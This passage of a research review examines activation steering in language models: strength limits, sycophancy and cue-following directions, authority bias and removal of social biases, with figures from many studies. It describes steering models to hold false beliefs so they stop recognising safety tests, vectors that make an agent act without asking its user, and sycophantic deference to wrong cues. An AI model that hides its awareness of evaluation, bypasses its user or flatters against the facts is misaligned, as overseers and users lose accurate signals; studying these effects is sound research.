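| 0 | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| 2 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 3 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
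| 5 | 88% | 11% | <1% |

"Good" gains probability until α is about 2.2. By then "brilliant" has become so likely that the average rate exceeds 1, and "good" starts to lose probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that nearly every token's probability rises and then falls, and that tokens from the target concept peak later than the others. They observed the same rise and fall in real language models. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens under a sycophancy vector included "you", "superior" and "brilliant", and a response made of a handful of such words no longer works as flattery.

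Their analysis also suggests why some range of strengths usually works well. In a perfectly trained model, when the strength α is small, the added error in predicting ordinary text grows on average in proportion to α², while the logits change in proportion to α. Halving a small strength therefore keeps about half of the intended change but only a quarter of the added error. In tests on eleven models, the error curved upward around zero, as predicted, then levelled off at large strengths, where the prompt no longer affected the output.

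Increasing the strength of an added vector can quickly make responses incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a sweep on Qwen3.5-27B with vectors added at each of the first 16 layers. All 313 responses were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were at a strength of 3, and 4 at a strength of 5. An evaluation that counts only the unwanted behavior could score gibberish as a success.

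Raj tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, trying both to increase and to decrease each one. For each of these 56 cases, Raj tried vector strengths of up to 2 and selected the one that changed the behavior most without lowering accuracy on any of three general tests by more than a set limit. Raj then checked the selected strengths on new questions.

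With a limit of 1 percentage point, not steering was the best choice in 32 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 choices held up. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 held up, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. The rule used the pessimistic end of each accuracy estimate, so some failures at 1 point may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than a real drop in accuracy. The chosen vectors moved the probability of the target answer by about 12 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length barely moved it.

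Staying within the limit protected only the abilities that the rule measured. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on school maths problems, which the rule ignored, fell by 10 points on average, though each estimate used only 64 questions. The effect didn't always carry over from multiple choice to free text. It did for sycophancy, which a judge model rated on a scale from 0 to 4 at 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. But hallucination rose slightly whether the vector was added or subtracted.

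### Whether the range narrows in larger models

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering changed refusal rates less as model size increased. It suggests that the additional computation in larger models outweighs the vector's effect. If larger models need stronger steering to change their answers, the usable range of steering strengths could eventually disappear.

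A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a small experiment on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Its author wanted to know whether steering could continue to prevent models from recognising safety tests. This means making a model believe something false, so the experiment tried to induce a false belief about the caracara, which is a falcon. The author had Claude compute a vector by subtracting the activation at "hawk" from the activation at "owl" in a sentence about the caracara. Claude then asked each model what type of bird a caracara is, at many steering strengths, and recorded how often the answer contained "owl". Five simple Python problems tested whether the model could still do other work.

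Smaller models had a range of vector strengths at which they answered "owl" and could still write code. This range was narrower in larger models, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The three smaller models showed the same pattern on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet.

The experiment used only three factual questions, and each vector came from a single pair of words. Using false facts as targets probably matters even more. The author suspects that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly and across more layers, so adding one vector can't override them. The last-layer example suggests a simpler possibility. A model that gives "falcon" a higher probability starts with a larger gap between the logits, so adding the same vector has less effect on the answer. Neither explanation implies that a large model's tendency to flatter,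 where there is no known fact to override, would be equally hard to shift.

Commenters raised other objections. One argued that the experiment had used the crudest form of steering. Larger models may arrange concepts in more complex shapes, so that a straight push takes the activation outside its normal region, and better methods might avoid this. The author replied that safety would then depend on somebody continually finding better methods. Another commenter recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions, and said that a method working through the model's weights had met no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. A third suggested that Google might do something to its open models, for safety reasons, that makes simple steering fail. The author thought it unlikely that Google had done this deliberately, but left open that normal safety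 training had caused it by accident. (Some models also recover from steering partway through a response, which would narrow the range further.)

Results on other models so far make a general breakdown look doubtful. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites findings that steerability depends heavily on the behavior and has no simple relation to model size. Skifstad and colleagues used a feedback method to steer eight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, though they ran fewer tests on the two largest. At each layer, the method measures how far the activation already extends along the direction and adjusts the push according to how much is missing, using the Jacobians to account for later layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut toxic continuations from 3.7% to 0.2% without lowering the MMLU score. Steering the same model to be more truthful raised its score for truthful and informative answers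 from 55 to 85 but lowered its MMLU score from 83 to 75.

### Five trait vectors and one shared behavior

A vector can have a strong and coherent effect on a behavior other than the one in its name. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. Each vector came from a linear probe trained on prompts that called for more or less of the trait. (The probe worked on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features, and Yap converted its weights back into an ordinary steering vector.)

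The model then worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Adding the autonomy vector at strength 2 cut these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. At strength 5, the model made no tool calls at all. The vector had no significant effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing its response, so it seems to have worked by changing how the model processed the prompt.

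Yap measured every vector's effect on every trait. The table gives the change divided by the typical spread between tasks, so that 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one:

| Vector added | Its own trait | Not asking the user | Number of other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
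| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

All five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user. The deference vector made it less deferential, and the persistence vector made it give up sooner. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly control how readily the model acts by itself.

This conclusion is shaky for the persistence and risk-taking vectors. A task counted as autonomous if the model asked no questions, even if it did nothing. These two vectors did not significantly increase other tool calls, so they may only have made the model less active. With the other three vectors, the model did act instead of asking. These results come from one model and 50 tasks.

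The five vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.09. Most belonged to different layers, and comparing vectors across layers means little, but the tool-use and risk-taking vectors shared a layer and had a cosine similarity of −0.065. Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect because the logits depend on Jv rather than on v itself. For example, if raising either of two numbers in the activation lowers the logit for asking by the same amount, then adding (1, 0) has the same effect on that logit as adding (0, 1), although the two vectors are perpendicular.

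Raj tested this relationship more systematically by adding the vector for one behavior and measuring another, always comparing vectors from the same layer at the same relative strength. Over 1,176 measurements, the correlation between the cosine similarity of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behavior was only 0.29. With signs ignored, the correlation was 0.04, so the angle between two vectors was almost useless for predicting how strongly one would affect the other's behavior.

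A vector's name therefore describes the examples the researcher contrasted. The same is true of persona vectors, whose names come from a description that a person supplies. To show that the name also fits the effect, a researcher has to measure related behaviors and find that the named one changes most. None of Yap's five vectors passed this test, but they differed in what the model did instead of asking. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. "Asks less and searches more" would describe the tool-use vector better than "eager to use tools".

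## Testing directions for answers swayed by irrelevant cues

Yap derived vectors from prompts that called for a trait, whether or not the model then showed it. Gupta and colleagues instead sorted their examples by what the model did, in the fullest test so far of directions for this kind of tendency. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an irrelevant cue toward a wrong answer, and compared activations when a model followed the cue with activations when it didn't.

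### Seven cues and two groups of answers

The cues came from an existing benchmark:

| Cue | What it adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Suggested Answer | The user's guess, such as "I think the answer is C" |
| Post Hoc | A fake earlier turn in which the model has already chosen the wrong answer |
| Distractor Argument | A plausible argument for the wrong answer that doesn't address the question |
| Distractor Fact | A true but irrelevant statement that points toward the wrong answer |
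| Wrong Few-Shot | Worked examples with wrong answers |
| Spurious Few-Shot Squares | Worked examples in which the word "squares" at the end of a question goes with a particular answer |
| Spurious Few-Shot Hindsight | Worked examples that reward judging a decision by how it turned out |

The researchers asked each question with and without the cue. They told the models to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and read the answer from the letters' logits. They tested chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. The questions for the first six cues came from MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The questions for the hindsight cue came from one separate dataset.

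An answer counted as "flipped" if the model was right without the cue but chose the cue's letter with it, and as "resisted" if the model was right both times. The researchers dropped all other cases, such as questions the model got wrong without the cue. This left 5,953 flipped and 6,733 resisted answers for Llama. OLMo-2 followed the Post Hoc cue about 99% of the time, which left too few resisted answers to test a direction for it.

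The direction for each cue is the mean activation at the last prompt token when the model flipped its answer, minus the mean when it resisted the cue. Both groups of prompts contain the cue, so the direction can't simply represent the cue's presence. It could still represent a particular answer letter if the cues favoured some letters over others. The researchers balanced the letters within each group and repeated the test, and the results changed very little. Uncertainty is harder to rule out, because if a model flips mostly on questions where it was unsure, a direction for uncertainty would also separate the two groups.

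### Predicting flips on a new dataset

A direction estimated on trivia might work only on trivia, so Gupta and colleagues computed a direction from each of four datasets, averaged the directions from three, and tested the average on the fourth. They repeated this until each dataset had been held out.

They used AUROC, as in AxBench. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped case scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen resisted one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two flipped cases score 5 and 3, and two resisted cases score 4 and 1. The flipped case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold used to separate the groups, or on how many cases each group contains.

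Model averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. The directions beat random ones in all 116 combinations of cue, dataset and model, but in some only narrowly. Suggested Answer was among the easiest cues to predict, at 0.76 to 0.88, while Wrong Few-Shot reached only 0.60 in Mistral. These scores combine all the layers, and a single well-chosen layer did better. In Llama, layer 17 of 32 scored 0.82 alone, compared with 0.74 for all layers combined. The best layer was between 55% and 74% of the way through the network in every model family.

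### How much of the bias the subtraction removed

To test whether the directions affect answers, the researchers subtracted them from the last token's activation at every layer. They tried seven strengths on each model and kept the one that corrected the most flipped answers while leaving at least 90% of the resisted answers correct.

| Model | AUROC on held-out datasets | Flipped answers corrected | Resisted answers still correct |
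|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 7.4% | 96.4% |

A random direction of the same strength corrected under 5% of the flipped answers, so the choice of direction matters. But even in Qwen, the best case, about 80% of the flipped answers stayed wrong.

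The net benefit is smaller than it appears from the table. Qwen resisted the cues about three times as often as it followed them, so spoiling even a small share of the resisted answers affects many questions. If the average rates are applied to Qwen's totals, the subtraction would correct roughly 740 flipped answers and spoil roughly 620 correct ones. The same estimate for Gemma is about 760 corrected and 260 spoiled.

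Increasing the strength of the push from 0.1 to 0.5 raised Llama's average correction rate to 29%, but this setting failed the 90% requirement for resisted answers.

Making a model less likely to choose a wrong answer also doesn't guarantee that it will choose the right one. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) showed Llama-3.1-8B a question along with arguments from three other models, all for the same wrong answer. They then subtracted the difference between the average activations with and without these arguments. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 10.5. The rest went to the other two wrong options.

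### Where in training the directions arise

Gupta and colleagues also tested the cues on each family's base model. In four of the five families, the base model produced 0.2% to 3.9% as many flipped answers as the chat model. Llama's base model flipped 11 answers, while its chat model flipped nearly 6,000.

The base model flipped too rarely for the researchers to estimate a direction from its own behavior, so they used the chat model's labels. They gave the base model the same prompts and tested whether its activations predicted which questions the chat model would flip on. Because answers to harder questions might flip more easily, they repeated the test without the cue and subtracted the result. The cue added only 0.01 to 0.09 to the AUROC in these four families. In the chat models, the directions beat random ones by 0.20 to 0.31, though this figure includes any effect of difficulty. The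 base and chat directions were also nearly perpendicular, with average cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.10.

Qwen was the exception, as its base model flipped more often than its chat model (5,580 times versus 3,677). Qwen2.5's developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may have taught the base model to follow cues. Comparing finished models can't test this explanation.

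OLMo-2's developers released the model at several stages of training, so the researchers could look for when the change occurred. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7%. After this stage, the directions were already close to those of the finished model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83. Their AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.759 for the finished model's directions.

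Other evidence complicates the conclusion that tuning creates the susceptibility. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and chat models in four families under three kinds of pressure from other models. The base model was swayed at least as often as the chat model in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Their prompts ended with "The correct answer is (", which forces even a base model to produce a letter. Gupta and colleagues instead gave base models prompts written for chat models, and some of these models rarely produced a usable letter when the prompt contained a distractor argument.

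This difference in format could matter a great deal. A base model that answered "A" to every question would be right whenever A was correct, and it would look perfectly resistant because the cue would never change its answer. Llama's base model had about a quarter as many usable answers as the chat model, which is roughly what always answering "A" would produce, though other explanations would also fit.

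The kind of cue also matters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five lineages. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. When the user objected to an answer the model had already given, base models seldom dropped it, but all the tuned models did. This fits one result of the borrowed-label test, in which Suggested Answer was the only cue that clearly raised the AUROC in the base models. It added 0.17, while the five other cues tested added 0.03 on average.

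The stage at which cue-following develops can also vary with the training recipe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during direct preference optimization, a later stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its comparison started after supervised fine-tuning, so it would have missed any earlier rise. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found persona directions, including one for sycophancy, during pretraining and showed that they still steered the models after tuning. These results suggest that tuning greatly strengthens some forms of cue-following, but that base models already have the beginnings of others.

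### How far the directions overlap

If every cue worked through one general readiness to be swayed, the seven directions should be nearly the same. Post Hoc and Suggested Answer are a good pair to compare because both anchor the model to a letter, one through its own supposed earlier answer and the other through the user's guess. The cosine similarity between their directions was −0.25 in Llama, 0.12 in Mistral and 0.33 to 0.40 in the other three models. Random vectors with this many dimensions would have a similarity near 0, so the higher values reflect some real overlap. But in Qwen, directions for the same cue from different datasets had an average similarity of 0.69, about twice the 0.34 between these two cues.

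How much the directions overlap depends on the model. In Qwen, the directions for Suggested Answer, Distractor Fact, Wrong Few-Shot and Spurious Few-Shot Squares had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.85. In Llama, only one of the same six pairs exceeded 0.10.

The effects overlap more than the angles suggest. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the direction for one cue while the model faced another, this time choosing the strength that corrected the most answers:

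| Direction subtracted | Llama: flipped answers corrected | Qwen: flipped answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another cue's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

In Llama, another cue's direction achieved three quarters of the correction, although directions for different cues were almost perpendicular on average. Raj found that the angle between two vectors is a poor predictor of their effects on each other's behavior, which seems to be true here too. Each cue's own direction still worked best, and in every case the researchers tested on these two models, it also predicted flips better than a single direction estimated from all the other cues.

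These results describe a fairly small model at the point when it chooses an answer letter. In a pilot with step-by-step reasoning, the directions were much weaker and largely perpendicular to those found for single-letter answers. A vector that corrects quick answers may therefore do little for a model that is swayed partway through its reasoning.

### Deferring to a source or to a user

*Authority Bias in Language Models* tested larger models, which answered in sentences. The prompt offered two possible answers to a trivia question and included a note giving the wrong one as correct "according to the verified source". The note flipped between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models, but only 0.6% in Gemini-3.1-Pro.

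The researchers estimated one direction for deference to a source and another for deference to a user who claims expertise. Each came from subtracting the average activation without an endorsement from the average with a wrong one. The source and user directions were almost the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.995. Projecting them out nevertheless had different effects. The table shows the change in how often the model gave the wrong answer, in percentage points:

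| Model | Direction removed | When a source endorses it | When the user endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0 | −34 |

In the first two models, removing each direction mainly reduced deference to the matching speaker. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing a direction for the general assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion from that model's results.

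In GPT-OSS, the user and source directions have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so projecting out the user direction also removes about 90% of any shift along the source direction. Yet doing so reduced deference to the source by only 9 points, which is puzzling because the remaining 10% would have to produce most of the effect. The researchers suggest that both directions mostly represent the presence of an endorsement, and that a small remainder represents who made it.

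A separate experiment supports the second part of this idea. The researchers took the difference between activations for source and user endorsements, removed what the two had in common, and added the result to the activations at the endorsement's tokens. Shifting a source endorsement toward a user endorsement in this way closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance between them, with the text unchanged.

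These reductions look far larger than the 7% to 20% that Gupta and colleagues achieved, but the two tests differ in important ways. With only two options, a model that abandons the wrong answer must choose the right one. The source direction also comes from comparing prompts with and without an endorsement, so removing it may make the model process the prompt as if the note were missing. That would help when the note is false, but the model would also lose the information in a true note. The experiment didn't test whether the models could still learn from correct sources.

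The automatic scoring also counted a contradictory answer as a recovery. After the researchers removed a more general authority direction, OLMo-3.1 still wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added a tag with the correct year. The researchers detected no loss of accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but their samples were too small to rule out losses of 6 to 14 points.

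The cues swayed Gemma-4's answers, but intervening on the directions had little effect. The source's note flipped 63% of its correct answers, while projecting out the authority direction reduced its wrong answers by only 3 points. So a model can have a strong tendency that this method fails to control.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) report a negative result in three other models in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They added a wrong hint from a physician to four-option medical questions and recorded how the hint changed the activation on each question. Adding that change to the same question's activation without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the answer flips the hint had caused. Adding the average change over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the signal is specific to each question and that no general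 "trust more" direction exists.

The first half of that conclusion is easier to accept than the second. The change on each question includes a push toward a particular letter. Averaging over questions with different hinted letters cancels that push, so the averaged vector can't push the model toward any letter when the prompt contains no hint. Joswin and colleagues ran a fairer test, using prompts that already contained a hint from a first-year medical student. They added the average difference between the physician's and the student's effects, and this also did almost nothing. But they added it at the layer where the hinted letter overtakes the correct one. By then the model may already have converted trust into a preference for one letter, so extra trust could come too late. Testing earlier layers would help settle this.

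### A reduction that random directions matched

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to a wider range of biases in much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It grouped the biases into four families: errors of judgment, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number; preferences that depend on the order of two items; social stereotypes; and response habits, such as choosing the first option in a survey.

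Huang and colleagues first used probes to distinguish ordinary biased prompts from prompts that included an instruction to think carefully. The probes were over 99% accurate even at layer 0, before the model had done any real processing. The researchers realised that the probes were detecting the instruction, and redesigned the prompts so that both versions contained similar guidance. For judgment biases, one version described mental shortcuts as efficient and reasonable, and the other warned that they can cause errors.

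Average accuracy was still 97.8%, which they take as evidence that the models represent the biases as directions. However, the labels record which guidance the prompt contained, and a model can process advice to trust a shortcut without following it. For judgment biases, accuracy averaged 99.8% over all 80 layers, so it must also have been high in the early layers, which was the warning sign in the first experiment.

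Subtracting the directions reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%, a seemingly better result than that of Gupta and colleagues, but random directions had a similar effect. Huang and colleagues compared each learned direction with 100 random ones at the same strength, in both models and all four families. The learned directions lowered the bias score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.116 to 0.130. The random directions lowered it by 0.087 to 0.145 on average. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and in three cases the random directions did better.

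Directions perpendicular to the learned ones also worked about as well, and a direction for one family of biases reduced the other families almost as much as the family it was learned from. Huang and colleagues still argue that the learned directions capture something meaningful, because those directions had an overall advantage of 1.6%. They also discuss a simpler explanation, that any large enough shift disrupts the biased responses.

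Steering this way can also lower a model's general performance, which is easy to miss in the headline figures. Llama lost less than 1 point on average across 25 benchmarks at a strength of 0.1, but bias fell by only 5% to 9% at that strength. Its larger reductions, of 26% to 30%, came at strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. Qwen lost 19 points on average when steered against judgment biases at a strength of 2.2. In preliminary runs, accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, fell to zero at strengths of 1 or more.

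## Removing a social bias and what else changes

One of the earliest attempts to remove a bias by deleting a direction used word vectors like those behind the "King" and "Queen" analogy. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers that an algorithm had learned from Google News articles. The title is an analogy they found in these vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" also led from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

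### The gender direction in word vectors

To find a direction for gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The first principal component of the ten differences accounted for most of the variation among them, so they used it as the gender direction, g. They scaled g to length 1 and projected it out of the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, replacing each vector w with w − (w·g)g.

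Suppose that word vectors had only two numbers and that g = (0.6, 0.8), with the female end positive (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Vector before | Dot product with g | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| receptionist | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| captain | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

For "nurse", the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2g, which is (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the dot product of this new vector with g is 0. "Nurse" is then equally similar to "she" and "he", provided that those two words differ only along g. The method made sure of this for a list of gendered pairs by averaging away their other differences. (It also rescaled every vector to length 1, which the table leaves out.)

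Some words, such as "queen", are gendered by definition and should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 such words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words in the collection. They exempted these words from the projection.

Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped before the projection and 6% after it. The original vectors gave "nurse" as the female counterpart of "doctor", and the altered ones gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

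### What the projection left behind

In the table, "nurse" and "receptionist" still point the same way after the projection, and "captain" points the opposite way. Anyone who knows that "nurse" is stereotypically female could therefore guess the same of "receptionist". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such associations, which they called indirect bias, but found it hard to measure how well their method removed them.

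Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remained. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, excluding words like "queen", and clustered the altered vectors into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the projection. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98%.

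Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction provides a way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. They worry that a program for screening CVs could still learn to favour words typical of men's CVs. Their experiments show that the gender information is available to such a program, but not that any particular program would use it.

More thorough linear methods have the same weakness. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested LEACE, a method designed to stop any linear classifier from predicting a concept. After LEACE removed gender from GloVe word vectors, a nonlinear classifier still predicted it with 96.3% accuracy. Other methods reduced accuracy to about 53%, close to guessing, but they also lowered the vectors' score on a word-similarity test from 0.70 to between 0.56 and 0.58.

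### Gender vectors in language models

A language model works out gender from context, so researchers have to estimate the direction from whole prompts. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, did this without labelling any examples by hand. They gave eight chat models a series of sentences and asked which gender each sentence described. For each prompt they computed

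s = P(female words) − P(male words)

from the model's probabilities for the next token. Prompts with s above 0.05 formed a female group, those below −0.05 a male group, and the rest a neutral group. The researchers subtracted the neutral group's average activation from every other activation. They then averaged each gendered group, weighting each prompt by the size of s, so that a prompt with s = 0.9 counted nine times as much as one with s = 0.1. After rescaling both averages to length 1, they subtracted the male one from the female one.

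They projected the resulting vector out at one layer, for every token in the prompt. Their bias score is the root mean square of s, which is 0 if the model always gives the two genders equal probability and 1 if it is always certain of one. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | No steering | Difference of means removed | Weighted vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
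| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The weighted vector did better than the difference of means in six of the eight models. However, the score is a poor measure of unfairness. Most of the sentences contained gendered words, and the researchers replaced these with neutral ones in only half of the dataset. If a sentence is about a woman and the model correctly answers "female", its bias score still rises. A score near 0 may therefore mean that the model can no longer identify the gender of the person described.

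Two further tests on Qwen-1.8B come closer to measuring stereotypes. In one, the researchers asked the model what a person with a given first name does for a living. Removing the vector narrowed the gap between women's and men's names for most of the job titles with the largest gaps, which included "nurse" and "software engineer".

The other test asked the model to fill in a missing pronoun. A prompt's position along the vector had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's preference for "she" or "he", but most positions were positive, even for many prompts where the model preferred "he". Projecting out the vector therefore corrected the male-leaning prompts too little. The researchers got better results by subtracting the average activation over a third of the test examples, then removing 1.5 times the remaining component along the vector.

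### Setting a neutral value

Projecting out moves every activation to position 0 along a direction, which is only neutral if the two groups lie on either side of 0. Suppose prompts about men average 6 along the gender direction and prompts about women average 10. Projecting out would move both to 0, which is far from where the model normally operates. A gentler edit moves both to the midpoint:

h′ = h − (h·u)u + 8u

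*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applies this kind of edit to models that screen job applicants. In simple tests, an instruction to avoid discrimination removed most bias. With realistic details added, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

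The researchers estimated race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial scenarios, then moved every activation to the midpoint along these directions at each layer. This reduced the differences to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. MMLU accuracy fell by under 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. In preliminary tests, setting the positions along these directions to zero had damaged Gemma-3 so badly that it couldn't give valid answers.

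### Vectors for eight social biases

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) estimated vectors for eight kinds of bias in Mistral 7B: age, appearance, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and socioeconomic status. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. Half the questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is something like "Can't answer". The other half give enough information to choose one of the people.

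In one ambiguous question, the police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider for speeding, and the model has to say who was driving. Mistral chose David Li. With the steering vector added, it chose "Can't answer".

Each vector came from 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer letter, with the less stereotyped answer as the positive example. The researchers took the first principal component of the differences and added it at layer 13 or 14, at a strength chosen on separate questions. The table shows average scores for each benchmark, where higher is better:

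| Test | No steering | Prompt asking for fairness | Fine-tuning on the same data | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, new questions | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias, which uses jailbreak prompts | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet | 70.6 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

The gain was 12.8 points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias and 1 on StereoSet, so much of the improvement depended on the kind of test. On StereoSet, the religion vector lowered the religion score from 87.6 to 83.5. The comparison did not include random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the directions chosen.

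Steering has also modestly reduced a bias against dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models continue a text in African American English or switch to standard American English. Steering reduced a log-probability measure of this bias by 7% to 21%, while fine-tuning a small set of added weights reduced it by 3% to 10%. Even after steering, the models matched the text's dialect only 50% to 66% of the time.

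### When reducing one bias worsens another

Siddique and colleagues tested each vector on the bias it targeted. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, also measured the biases that an intervention did not target. They tested ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on biases about gender, race, religion and profession, using four methods:

- projecting out a bias direction at the second-to-last layer
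- projecting it out at each of the last five layers
- adding an instruction to avoid the bias
- BiasEdit, which trains small networks to edit the model's weights.

For the two projection methods, the researchers ran the model on contrasting phrases, such as "He is" and "She is", and took the first principal component of the differences. They applied each method to each model, targeting one bias at a time, and measured all four biases in each experiment. This gave 160 experiments and 640 measurements.

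The measurements came from StereoSet, which gives a context and three possible continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, one continuation fits a stereotype about his English, one contradicts the stereotype, and one is an irrelevant remark about dogs. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more probable than the contradicting one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score, LMS, is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of these two to the irrelevant one. An overall score combines them:

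ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72.

The overall score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments. The overall score for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements. Targeting race lowered the score for race by 1.7 points on average and the score for profession by 3.2. Chand and colleagues think models represent these concepts in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others.

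However, the ICAT score can fall even when bias decreases. If an intervention brought the SS in the example from 60 to a perfect 50 but lowered the LMS from 90 to 70, the ICAT score would fall from 72 to 70. Some of the reported harm is therefore a loss of coherence. The religion score is also noisy because it is based on 78 examples, so a change in one moves the SS by 1.3 points.

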